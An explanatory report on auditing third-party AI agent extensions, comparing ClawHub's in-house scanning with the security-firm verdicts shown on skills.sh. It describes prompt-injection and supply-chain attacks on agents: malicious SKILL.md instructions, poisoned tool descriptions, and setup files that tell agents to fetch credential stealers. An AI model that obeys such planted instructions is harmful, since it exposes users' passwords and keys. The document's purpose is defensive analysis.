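# Auditing AI agent extensions: who should inspect them and what an audit standard would require

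## Agent extensions and what it means to audit one

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The user states a goal, and the model picks an action, such as opening a file, running a command or calling an online service. The surrounding software performs the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way on the user's computer. Such an agent has broad general knowledge but lacks information about a particular company's expense forms or a particular laboratory's database. Extensions, meaning anything a third party supplies that adds abilities to an agent, fill this gap.

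Anyone can publish an extension, and people who don't know the publisher can install it with one command. It then runs with the agent's access to files, accounts and money. Some registries run automated checks, security firms post verdicts, some companies keep lists of approved extensions, and software makers advise users to read the files before installing. No independent auditor appears to inspect extensions routinely against a shared standard. Who should do that work and what the standard would have to contain are open questions.

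### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md and may also contain scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format. SKILL.md begins with a short block of metadata, in which only a name and a description are required. Instructions in ordinary prose follow, and the format places no restrictions on them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. In its example, Claude, Anthropic's model, already understood PDFs but had trouble filling in forms, so the skill supplies form-filling instructions and a ready-made script that extracts a document's form fields.

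An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* gives examples of servers for documents, databases, team chat and calendars. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model treats the description as trusted context, so a hostile description can steer the model. The official Model Context Protocol specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution and treats their descriptions as untrusted by default unless the server is trustworthy.

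A plugin packages several components as one unit. In Claude Code, it can combine skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. It usually includes a manifest, a machine-readable file that generally states what an extension is, who made it and what access it needs. Claude Code's manifest needs to contain little more than a name. According to Anthropic's documentation, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you," meaning with the user's permissions.

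### One harmless skill, from publication to use

Users and agents find extensions through registries, which are public catalogues. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* explains that OpenClaw can use models from several companies. One ClawHub entry is *Weather*, a small skill that the developer Peter Steinberger published under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it. Its registry page shows the publisher, the version number and the results of two automated checks, both "Benign".

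A user installs the skill by typing one line. ClawHub also offers prompts that a user can paste into OpenClaw to have the agent install a skill. One of these prompts is for ClawKK's *Weather*, a different skill with the same name and one-line description, so the name and description are not enough to identify a skill.

The agent then loads skills in stages, as Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes for Claude and the specification recommends for every agent. At startup, the software adds the name and description of each installed skill to the model's standing instructions. If the user asks for the weather in London, the model matches the request to the weather skill's description and loads the full SKILL.md file into its context, the text it is working from. That file, reproduced on OpenClaw's *Weather* page, names two free forecasting services, gives sample commands for fetching a forecast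 with curl (a standard program for retrieving web pages), and adds a few tips, such as using airport codes for places. The agent runs the command for London, receives one line of text and answers the user.

The folder contains no program code. The skill works only because an agent reads its sentences and sample commands and acts on them. If someone added a sentence telling the agent to send a password file along with the request, it would reach the model the same way, and the agent might well comply. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, call the file "operational text" for this reason. When a skill does include scripts, Claude normally runs them without loading their code into its context, so it sees only the output and may never read the program it has just run.

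The skill also has no account or permissions of its own. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. Through Anthropic's API, skills run in a closed container without internet access, so the weather skill could not work there. The harm a bad skill can do therefore depends partly on where it runs, which an inspector cannot tell from the folder alone.

### How many there are

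Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard, Agent Skills, that December. By 22 October 2026, when Anthropic transferred the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. In the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, Jones attributes both figures to a single registry, skills.sh, which the web-hosting company Vercel launched as a directory and leaderboard.

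The totals therefore don't show how many skills exist or how many people use them, since one person can account for many installations and other catalogues list their own skills. Even so, the growth is steep. In February 2026, *Skills Night* (Qu, 2026) reported just over 69,000 skills and 2 million installations on skills.sh. Saha and colleagues gave 91,000 skills for the same registry in May. Most of the rise to a million must have come in the following five months, unless the registry changed what it counts.

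According to Anthropic's *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard*, people who are not developers wrote some of the most popular skills on skills.sh. Being open to such writers is much of the appeal of a prose format, but it also means that many authors have never followed the review habits of professional programmers.

### Malicious, careless and over-privileged extensions

A malicious extension is one whose publisher intends harm. It may contain harmful code or direct the agent to use its ordinary tools for something other than the extension's stated purpose. Attackers have done this at scale, notably in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub. TechRadar also reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco tested a third-party OpenClaw skill and found that it sent data out and gave the agent hidden instructions without the user's knowledge.

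Some extensions give bad results because honest publishers made them carelessly. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source program office (GW OSPO), cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, that scored more than 47,000 skills. Their mean quality was 6.2 out of 12, although well-built skills raised agents' success rates by 16 percentage points on average. When an instructor at the university read engineering skills with students, many were neatly organised but showed no sign that anyone competent had tried them on a real problem. Skills also give bad results when they go out of date. One that prepares research budgets will keep producing tidy spreadsheets from last year's rates after the rules change. Its users will find this hard to notice, because they installed it for expertise they lacked.

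An over-privileged extension is honestly described and may work well, but it has more access than its purpose needs. The weather skill requires no passwords or keys, which ClawHub's automated assessment rated "proportionate to its function". If it also required access to the user's mailbox to find upcoming trips, its forecasts would be no better, and anyone who later took over the publisher's account could get into the mail of every user who accepted the update.

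Code review, in which a programmer reads source code for faults, catches some of these problems but misses malicious instructions written in prose. Saha and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of real ClawHub skills without changing what the skills did, and agents chose the altered version in 77.6% of paired trials on average. The experiment measured which skills agents chose, not whether any damage resulted, but it shows that wording alone can change what an agent does.

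Code review also misses anything that arrives after the review. skills.sh's *web-design-guidelines* (2026), a skill with about 840,000 installations, checks website code against design rules that it fetches from a web address before each use. This isn't dishonest, and it keeps the rules current, but a reviewer who reads the folder sees the address but not the rules. Whoever controls the file at that address can change the agent's instructions without releasing a new version of the skill.

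A careless skill may have faultless code but use the wrong method, and spotting that takes someone who knows the subject. To find excess access, a reviewer has to compare what the extension can reach with what it is for, and consider its permissions together. Reading files and using the network are both ordinary, but an extension that does both can send private files elsewhere. Yang and colleagues add that some weaknesses of a deployed agent appear only when someone interacts with it, so finding them requires testing, even after a careful reading of every file.

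### Scan, review, audit, certification

A scan is an automated check of an extension that returns a verdict or a list of warnings. It takes few enough resources that a registry can run it on every item. In a review, a person reads the extension and judges whether it is fit for use, usually on behalf of the organisation that wants to install it. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* contains an eight-step checklist for such reviews, which includes reading every file, running scripts in an isolated environment and listing each command the skill would have the agent run. Anthropic also sells business customers a scan that blocks skills showing signs of malice, and advises them to use it in addition to the checklist.

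An audit is an examination against written criteria by a named party who records the evidence and takes responsibility for the conclusion. Because the criteria are written down, a second examiner can repeat the work, and outsiders can use the recorded evidence to dispute it. A certification is a formal statement, based on an audit, that an extension or its maker meets a published standard. The issuer can withdraw it.

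Registries use these words more loosely. On skills.sh's *openclaw-config* (2026), the line "Audited by Snyk on Mar 7, 2026" appears above a risk level, a warning code and a paragraph of explanation from Snyk, a security firm. By the definitions above, this is a scan. The information may be useful, but a reader who takes the label literally will assume a kind of accountability that a scan does not provide.

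Independence means that the auditor neither made nor distributes what it audits and does not gain from a pass. Anthropic's guidance covers the first condition by recommending that skill authors not review their own work. The last condition is harder to meet, because an auditor gains from passing clients who can take their business elsewhere after a failure. Accreditation, which applies to auditors and not to extensions, is formal recognition by a higher body that an auditor is competent and impartial.

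### Knowing that the extension is the same one

A verdict applies only to the content the auditor examined, so users need a way to check that they are getting the same copy. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file or folder, and it changes if any of the content changes. For one type of downloadable MCP server, the Model Context Protocol documentation requires publishers to list a digest, and the installing software compares it with the downloaded file. A match shows that the file is the one listed, but not that it is safe.

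A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given private key approved content with a given digest. Only that holder can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature does not rule out a careless or hostile key holder.

Provenance is the wider record of who made an extension, from what source and by what process, in a form that others can verify. A transparency log is a public, append-only record that lets anyone detect hidden or altered entries. Revocation means withdrawing trust from an extension, a version or a signing key after release.

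A registry can verify who published an extension without inspecting the extension itself. The official Model Context Protocol registry, for example, ties each server's name to a verified GitHub account or web domain but leaves security scanning to others.

### Five questions for every case

Arrangements for checking extensions differ so much that their labels are a poor guide. Five questions make them comparable.

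1. Who inspects? It may be the registry, a security firm, the user's employer or an outside body, and each stands in a different relation to the publisher.
2. Who pays? Money from publishers, registries or users creates different reasons to be strict or lenient, and an inspection that nobody pays for is likely to be a shallow one.
3. What is examined? The answer may be the code alone, or also the prose, the requested access, the material fetched from elsewhere and the behaviour of an agent with the extension loaded.
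4. What evidence is published? A one-word verdict asks for trust, whereas criteria, findings and a digest of the examined content let others check the work.
5. What happens when the extension changes? Anthropic advises companies to fix the version they use and to give every update a full security review. Across a million skills that is a heavy demand, and an arrangement that does not meet it leaves users with a verdict on something they may no longer be running.

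## ClawHub: a registry that checks its own skills

The simplest way to check extensions is for the registry that distributes them to inspect them too, as ClawHub does. The OpenClaw project, which makes the agent, also runs ClawHub, pays for the checks and issues the verdicts. It takes no commission on skills that pass because ClawHub does not support paid skills, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*.

ClawHub opened with almost no checks. According to The Hacker News, anyone with an account at least one week old on GitHub, a code-sharing site, could upload a skill. The rule slowed down people who made throwaway accounts, but users learned nothing from it about a skill or its publisher.

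### ClawHavoc

By early February 2026 ClawHub held 2,857 skills, and the security company Koi examined all of them. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) classed 341 as malicious, about 12%, and attributed 335 of these to a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. Oren Yomtov, who led the research, searched with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding.

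The ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools such as video summarisers, cryptocurrency wallet trackers and automatic updaters. Another 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. The skills' documentation looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section told the reader to install a helper program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent by the month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The skill's folder could therefore contain no harmful program, because the documentation instructed users to install one from elsewhere.

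The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two hid a back door in code that otherwise worked as advertised. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where users keep their access keys, to an outside address. It had the same stated purpose as Steinberger's harmless *Weather*.

Malicious skills made up 12% of the catalogue, but far fewer than 12% of publishers had uploaded them. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, found that one account had published more than 300 infected skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Limiting how much a new account could upload might have stopped much of the campaign, or at least made it more laborious. By 16 February the catalogue had grown to over 10,700 skills and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, so their share had fallen below 8% even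 though their number had more than doubled. Koi sells protection against harmful extensions and so benefits from alarm about them, but it published the names of the first 341 malicious skills it found, which let others check its work.

### User reports, VirusTotal and ClawScan

Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, first added a way for signed-in users to report a skill. Each user could have 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported, according to The Hacker News. This system was quick to build, but it relies on victims noticing an attack, and there is little to notice when a program copies passwords. Four accounts acting together could also hide an honest competitor's skill. OpenClaw later chose a more cautious rule for plugin packages, which sends reports to moderators and doesn't hide packages automatically.

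Later in February, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal. As OpenClaw described the process, ClawHub packed each new skill into an archive so that identical content always gave the same digest, then looked up that digest in VirusTotal's database. If the database had no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploaded the archive. A language-model tool called Code Insight then examined SKILL.md and any scripts it referred to for signs such as downloads of outside code or instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated "benign", added a warning to "suspicious" ones and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones. It rescanned all active skills daily, so it could withdraw an approval when new evidence appeared.

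The announcement called the scan "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in ordinary language do not match any virus signature. Attackers soon found a simpler way around it by posting comments under popular, legitimate skills (Help Net Security, *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection*, 2026). The comments looked like technical advice but contained a command that installed Atomic Stealer. The scanner examined skill packages and not comments, so every skill involved could be correctly rated clean while its page was spreading malware.

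ClawHub also built a reviewer, ClawScan. OpenClaw says that the first version was Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, prompted to look for the agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its catalogues of common security weaknesses. One result from March 2026, on ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), gives the version examined, the date, a verdict of "Review", a confidence level of "medium" and the name of the language model, gpt-5-mini. It also explains the verdict, noting among other things that the skill relied on a command-line program it had not declared. ClawScan only reads skills and, according to another result page on ClawHub, does not execute them, so it cannot observe what an agent would do with them.

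Harmful skills still got through. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks. It found five harmful skills that users could still download. Two installed data-stealing software by much the same method as ClawHavoc, and at least one of these had a "Pass". Two others used people's agents to make money for the publisher, which involved nothing an antivirus program would recognise. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these cases. The return of the ClawHavoc method is still troubling, because ClawHub had already seen more than 300 examples of it.

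### From upload to verdict

On 1 June 2026, OpenClaw announced that it was working with the chip company NVIDIA and that every new version of a skill would be checked before it appeared in the catalogue. The design has four steps: scan, evaluate, write a Skill Card and sign.

In the scan, three tools examine the skill separately. Static analysis searches text and code for known danger signs, such as exposed passwords, commands that delete files and downloads from untrusted places. VirusTotal checks for known malware. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to find hidden instructions, excessive access and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its contents. Its findings are advisory and do not block a skill by themselves.

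ClawScan receives all three sets of results, along with the skill's provenance, metadata and moderation history, and returns one verdict: clean, suspicious or malicious. A publisher can attach a note explaining unusual behaviour, for instance that a skill uses the network only to fetch forecasts. The note can prevent false alarms, but it also gives the publisher's own account to the model that issues the verdict. Saha and colleagues showed that wording alone can change which skills agents choose, so a careful examiner would test whether such notes can change verdicts too.

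The Skill Card is a short document that lists who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details rather than copying them from the publisher's description.

The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines the two parts of the result that users see, a status and a risk level. The status indicates how users should react. It can be "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", with further labels for unfinished and failed checks. The risk level indicates how much power the skill would have when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts from a user's account may therefore show "Review" and "Medium" even though nobody suspects its author of wrongdoing. According to the documentation, even a "Pass" is not a guarantee.

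OpenClaw checks the verdict again when someone installs a skill. It refuses malicious releases, but prints the findings for those marked "Review" and continues the installation. The October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes some exceptions. Skills from official publishers and skills that come with OpenClaw bypass the check. Users can force some skills hosted on GitHub to install before the scan finishes. They can also use ClawHub to install listings from the skills.sh registry, which ClawHub labels as not scanned.

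ClawHub does not appear to have introduced the signing step. At the end of May 2026, its own process diagram marked signing as proposed and not yet implemented. In July, OpenClaw's *Skills* described missing signatures as "informational" unless ClawHub changed its policy. By October, that part of the documentation no longer mentioned signatures, and the audit page of late November lists no signing step. NVIDIA, by contrast, has adopted a format for skill signatures, which its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes.

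In the meantime, the command that verifies a ClawHub skill fetches a verdict from ClawHub's server and reports it. OpenClaw also records digests when it installs a skill, which lets it detect later changes to the local files. Neither measure would help much if an attacker took control of the server, because the attacker could then change both the skill and the verdict.

### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

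The June announcement came with a dataset and a study of it, *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues. They collected the latest public version of 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026 and recorded ClawScan's verdict on each, along with the results from static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector. They counted a "suspicious" or "malicious" result from a scanner as a flag, and a clean, outdated or missing result as no flag.

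At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the total, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. Of the 35,600, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, VirusTotal 5,225 and static analysis 4,434.

Koc and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of scanners in two ways. One is Jaccard overlap, the number of skills that both scanners flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. It runs from 0, when they share no flags, to 1, when they flag exactly the same skills. VirusTotal and SkillSpector flagged 3,286 of the same skills. Adding their totals counts those skills twice, so at least one scanner flagged 5,225 + 32,856 − 3,286 = 34,795 skills. The Jaccard overlap is 3,286 ÷ 34,795, or 0.094.

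Two scanners that flagged skills at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The calculation for the same two scanners follows.

1. Both flagged 3,286 skills and neither flagged 32,658, so they agreed on 35,944 of 67,453. Observed agreement is 0.533.
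2. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of all skills and SkillSpector 48.71%. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag 0.0775 × 0.4871 = 0.038 of the skills, and neither would flag 0.9225 × 0.5129 = 0.473. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.511.
3. Kappa is (0.533 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511), or 0.045.

The other pairs had similar results. The chance column shows how many flags two scanners would share if they flagged independently at these rates.

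| Pair of scanners | Skills both flagged | Expected by chance | Jaccard overlap | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 0.065 | 0.054 |

These values are low partly because SkillSpector flagged about six times as many skills as VirusTotal. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the Jaccard overlap would have been only 0.159 and kappa 0.162. Koc and colleagues use a scale on which any kappa up to 0.20 counts as "slight" agreement, so this pair could not have been rated higher. SkillSpector's high flag rate also helps explain the 81.9% figure. Of the skills flagged by only one scanner, 91% were flagged by SkillSpector, as expected of a scanner that flags almost half the catalogue.

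The two scanners' results are only weakly linked, even after allowing for the different rates at which they flag skills. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. A registry that relied on a single scanner would therefore get a very different list of problem skills depending on which one it picked.

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners disagree because each detects a different kind of risk, not because any of them is faulty. The tools' designs partly support this. Antivirus engines have little to examine in most skills, since only a fifth of those in the dataset include any file besides SKILL.md, while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and access. But scanners that raised many false alarms would also rarely agree. Telling specialised scanners from inaccurate ones requires knowing which flags were right, and the published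 dataset has no human judgements to compare them with.

### The missing SkillSpector results

The argument for specialisation rests on a contrast between two groups of skills. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan labelled suspicious, while VirusTotal flagged 12.7%. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 (72.8%) and SkillSpector only 14 (6.8%). Koc and colleagues consider this reversal the strongest single argument in their data for layered checks, and infer that a tool suited to finding excessive access is not the one that catches skills that steal credentials.

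The same paper reports that 192 of the 206 malicious skills have no SkillSpector result, and that SkillSpector flagged all of the other 14. Those 14 had an average risk score of 82.4, compared with 59.3 for suspicious skills. The 6.8% is therefore the share of malicious skills that had a result, and it does not measure whether SkillSpector can recognise a malicious skill.

The missing results are unlikely to be an accident, since only about 2% of skills in the whole dataset lack a SkillSpector result, compared with 93% of the malicious ones. The system may have blocked known malware before SkillSpector ran, or removed the files, but Koc and colleagues do not establish the cause. The 14 flags also do not prove that SkillSpector is good at catching malicious skills, because 14 is a small number and those skills may be unusual for the same reason they have results. OpenClaw's announcement repeats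 the figure of 14 out of 206 without mentioning the missing results, which would mislead anyone who read only the announcement about the scanner.

This problem barely affects the overlap figures. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 192 skills, its Jaccard overlap with VirusTotal would still be below 0.1.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 issued 99.6% of the verdicts with access to the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's 72.8% may partly reflect how much weight the model gave to a VirusTotal flag. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that SkillSpector, which also uses a language model, may share the judge's biases, but they argue that shared biases do not inflate disagreement between scanners. That addresses the concern for the overlap figures, but not for the contrast between suspicious and malicious skills, which depends on the verdicts. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206 malicious skills, and those verdicts were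 based on other information, such as provenance and moderation history.

Humans have confirmed that some of the skills in the collection are malicious, but the first release omits those labels. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often ClawScan flags a harmless skill or passes a harmful one. Koc and colleagues describe human review of disputed cases as the natural next step but do not commit to it.

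Of the six people who wrote the study, two work for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Both organisations have an interest in the conclusion that the scanners complement one another. The paper discloses these affiliations, but it also reports a figure that undermines that conclusion.

ClawHub has since changed its set of scanners, so a "Pass" from November rests on different tests from one given in June. The September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* adds A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By late November OpenClaw no longer listed VirusTotal, either on the audit page or among the inputs to ClawScan, and the page gives no reason for the change. VirusTotal had flagged most of the malicious skills in the May figures. The other tools may find the same skills, but the published data cannot show whether they do, because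 the SkillSpector results needed for a comparison are missing.

### Why "suspicious" does not mean "malicious"

ClawScan classified 61.9% of the skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. Counting both suspicious and malicious skills as dangerous would put the dangerous share of ClawHub at 38%, more than a hundred times the malicious share. Other studies' counts vary widely, partly because they define dangerous skills differently.

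Two cases from Koc and colleagues show why the categories need to stay separate. In the first, a known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill that controls Roku television devices. The skill does what it promises, but it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram and through a channel on the local machine, without properly disclosing these routes or making clear who is allowed to use them. ClawScan flagged it as suspicious. The warning is useful because a stranger might be able to exploit these routes, but the fault is in disclosure and access control, not the author's intentions. Treating the skill as malware would be unfair to the maintainer, while marking it clean would leave users unaware of the extra routes.

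The other skill copies a user's meeting notes from the Granola app to local files, using the login session already open on the computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan called it clean because the skill is open about what it does and needs that access to do it. The risk score reflects the access users give the skill when they install it. Users will differ on whether to accept that, and they can decide only if they see the score as well as the verdict.

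The boundary also depends on policy. ClawScan classed one browser-automation skill as malicious because it openly promoted ways to get past the tests websites use to block bots. The skill may not harm the person who installs it. ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute such a tool, but "malicious" then covers skills that help users break other people's rules as well as skills that steal from users.

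SkillSpector's category for sending data elsewhere applies to 3.9% of suspicious skills and 2.9% of clean ones. Koc and colleagues note that it appears more often among clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996), and explain that many honest tools have to send data somewhere. The explanation is sound, but the raw counts are misleading because there are many more clean skills.

With more than a third of the catalogue marked suspicious, users may also stop reading the warnings, as earlier research found programmers often do with automated code checks. For 56.3% of the suspicious skills, SkillSpector was the only scanner to flag them. These would be good candidates for human review, but there are over 14,000 of them.

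### Open evidence, internal judgement

ClawHub deserves credit for publishing material that outsiders can use to test its claims. The dataset contains each skill's verdict and scanner results, along with a cleaned copy of its content, under a licence that permits reuse. Anyone can repeat the agreement calculations or investigate the 192 missing results. In July 2026 the project released OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) as open-source software. It lets others run several scanners on a skill, pass the results to a judging model and compare the outcome with security benchmarks. By October the verification command could return the full reports from SkillSpector and A.I.G where ClawHub had kept them.

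The registry is sometimes strict with insiders, as the verdict on the maintainer's Roku skill shows, and about gaps in its own tools. After learning that A.I.G could not inspect one type of compiled Python file, ClawHub rejected skills containing such files until Tencent supplied a fix.

Even so, the project decides which scanners to use, which low-confidence findings to leave off the public page and which publishers count as official and skip the check at installation. It has reason to be strict, because another ClawHavoc would hurt its reputation, but also to be lenient, because a large catalogue makes its agent more attractive. Its documentation describes no outside party that tests the verdicts or can overrule them. Publishers who think a flag is wrong can ask for a review by writing to OpenClaw's security address, where users also report skills that the checks missed.

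## skills.sh: security firms' verdicts shown on a registry

ClawHub itself judges the skills it distributes, whereas Vercel leaves that job to outside security firms and shows their results on skills.sh. Vercel began doing this in February 2026, a month after it released the installer that skills.sh serves. The first three firms were Gen, which owns the antivirus brands Norton and Avast; Socket, which looks for harmful code in open-source packages; and Snyk. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* calls the results "independent security reports", and skills.sh shows them under the label "Security Audit". The skills.sh *API Reference* now lists two more firms, Runlayer and ZeroLeaks.

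Unlike ClawHub, skills.sh does not host the skills it lists. According to its *Terms of use*, it indexes public content from outside repositories, such as those on GitHub. A publisher can edit a skill in its repository at any time, and the next person to install it gets the edited version. Publishers upload nothing to skills.sh, so the registry cannot hold a new version back until someone has checked it.

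### From first installation to verdict

The first installation of a skill triggers the scans. Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) claims that the analysis takes place before the skill reaches the developer's machine, but according to the API documentation, the scans start after someone has installed the skill, and results can take a few minutes. If that is right, the first people to install a skill do so without a verdict.

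At launch, Vercel said the verdicts covered more than 60,000 skills. Neither Vercel nor the three original firms say how many of the million skills now listed have a current verdict.

skills.sh reduces each firm's result to "pass" (safe), "warn" (review recommended) or "fail" (likely dangerous). A bad result makes a skill harder to find but doesn't block it. Vercel hides skills flagged as malicious from its leaderboard and search results, and shows a warning to anyone who goes straight to the skill's page. Its installer also displays the results before installation. Vercel does not say how many firms must object before it hides a skill. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by Snyk, recommend a stricter rule, under which a registry would hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person had reviewed it.

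Vercel, Gen and Snyk all announced the arrangement without saying whether anyone pays for the scans. Gen (2026) called it a "strategic partnership". The security firms gain publicity either way, because their names appear where developers choose software, and Snyk used its announcement to promote its free scanner and its product for large companies. Other security firms can apply to Vercel to join through a partner form, according to skills.sh's *Contact*.

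Snyk also promised to re-evaluate skills as its detection improves and new threats emerge, but didn't say how often. Some checks do happen later. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *audit* (2026) of a skill that helps maintain software projects is dated 9 October, more than seven months after Snyk's *audit* (2026) of the same skill. The dates don't show whether a publisher's edit triggers a new scan.

### One result page, line by line

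Gen Agent Trust Hub's *clawhub* (2026) is a typical result page for a dangerous skill. It opens with the skill's name, the verdict "Fail" and the date, 29 March 2026. The next line gives the risk level, "CRITICAL", and three categories of problem: external downloads, remote code execution and command execution.

A finding explains each category. The first two describe a password-protected archive for Windows users and a script for Mac users to paste, which match the ClawHavoc method. The third is that the skill also promotes commands that work only while the malicious program is running. Two recommendations follow. One is that "AI detected serious security threats", and the other is that the skill contains four malicious web addresses, which Gen does not list. The page ends with the risk level again and the time of the analysis, to the minute.

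This is useful to someone about to install the skill. Gen's explanation is specific enough that a reader can open the skill and confirm it. But the page lacks several things an audit would include.

The verdict page states no criteria. Gen's press release defines each of its four risk classes in a single line, and it defines "Safe" as "Verified against security best practices" without naming the practices. The page also doesn't identify the version examined, so a reader who finds different text in the repository can't tell whether Gen missed something or the publisher changed the text. No person signs the verdict, and it has no expiry date, so a verdict from March looks just as valid in December. The registry's contact page explains how to report a malicious skill and how authors can have a listing corrected, hidden or redirected, but not how to contest a verdict.

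The lack of criteria makes some results impossible to interpret. Socket's *vercel* (2026) gives a "Fail" to a skill for managing websites hosted by Vercel, with one high-severity alert for an "Obfuscated File" and a confidence of 98%. The explanation beneath it reports no suspicious behaviour and describes the skill as benign and proportionate to its purpose. A fixed rule about hidden code may have overridden the written assessment, or the alert may have been a mistake. The skill's author would need to know which to fix the problem. The firms also disagree with one another, as ClawHub's scanners do. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *audit-skill* (2026) gives a skill a "Pass", while Snyk's *audit-skill* (2026) gives the same skill a "Fail", both dated 26 May.

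The failure to identify the version would be easier to fix. Socket's *agent-tools* (2026) already includes a package address ending in a 40-character hash that identifies the copy Socket examined. Gen also has a suitable method, which *Leading the Way for AI Agent Safety* (Corrons, 2026) calls a Skill ID. A digest of a compressed folder is unreliable because two archives of identical files can differ in their timestamps or the order of their contents. Gen's method therefore standardizes the file paths, computes a digest for each file, sorts the list and computes a final digest from it. Gen's result page for the *clawhub* skill doesn't show a Skill ID.

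### Clean in early July, malicious by the 11th

The missing version became a serious problem in the summer of 2026. In *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells agent security, traces a group of skills that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July an attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to the real one and copied Paperclip's entire repository, including its skills. The copies appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, still identical to the originals and harmless.

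On 11 July the attacker added a setup document to the skills. The document told the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and an agent would open the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. That day the group's leading skill was eighth on the registry's list of trending skills. The group kept trending through July, and by 2 August its install counters totalled more than 1.7 million.

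As Zenity Labs stresses, that total is not a number of people. It probably also overstates the number of separate installations. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six listed skills together showed 46,600, an average of nearly 7,800 each. Such even counts suggest that most installations included all six skills and so added to all six counters. By August several of the counters were near 300,000, which may be closer to the number of times a person or automated process installed the set. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that publishers can inflate download figures, and the number of victims is unknown.

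The same attacker's packages were caught much faster on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages. Outside researchers spotted one malicious package there in under two hours and a second within the hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Python packages contained the stealing program itself and the skills only told agents to fetch it. Still, the scans on skills.sh are supposed to catch a skill that tells an agent to download and run an unknown program.

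Zenity Labs does not report what verdicts the copies carried. Vercel hides skills flagged as malicious from its leaderboard, so the copies' place among the trending skills suggests that no verdict had triggered that rule. An early scan would have had nothing to find. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *paperclip-create-agent* (2026) shows that Gen passed one of the genuine Paperclip skills in March, and exact copies would have deserved the same result until 11 July.

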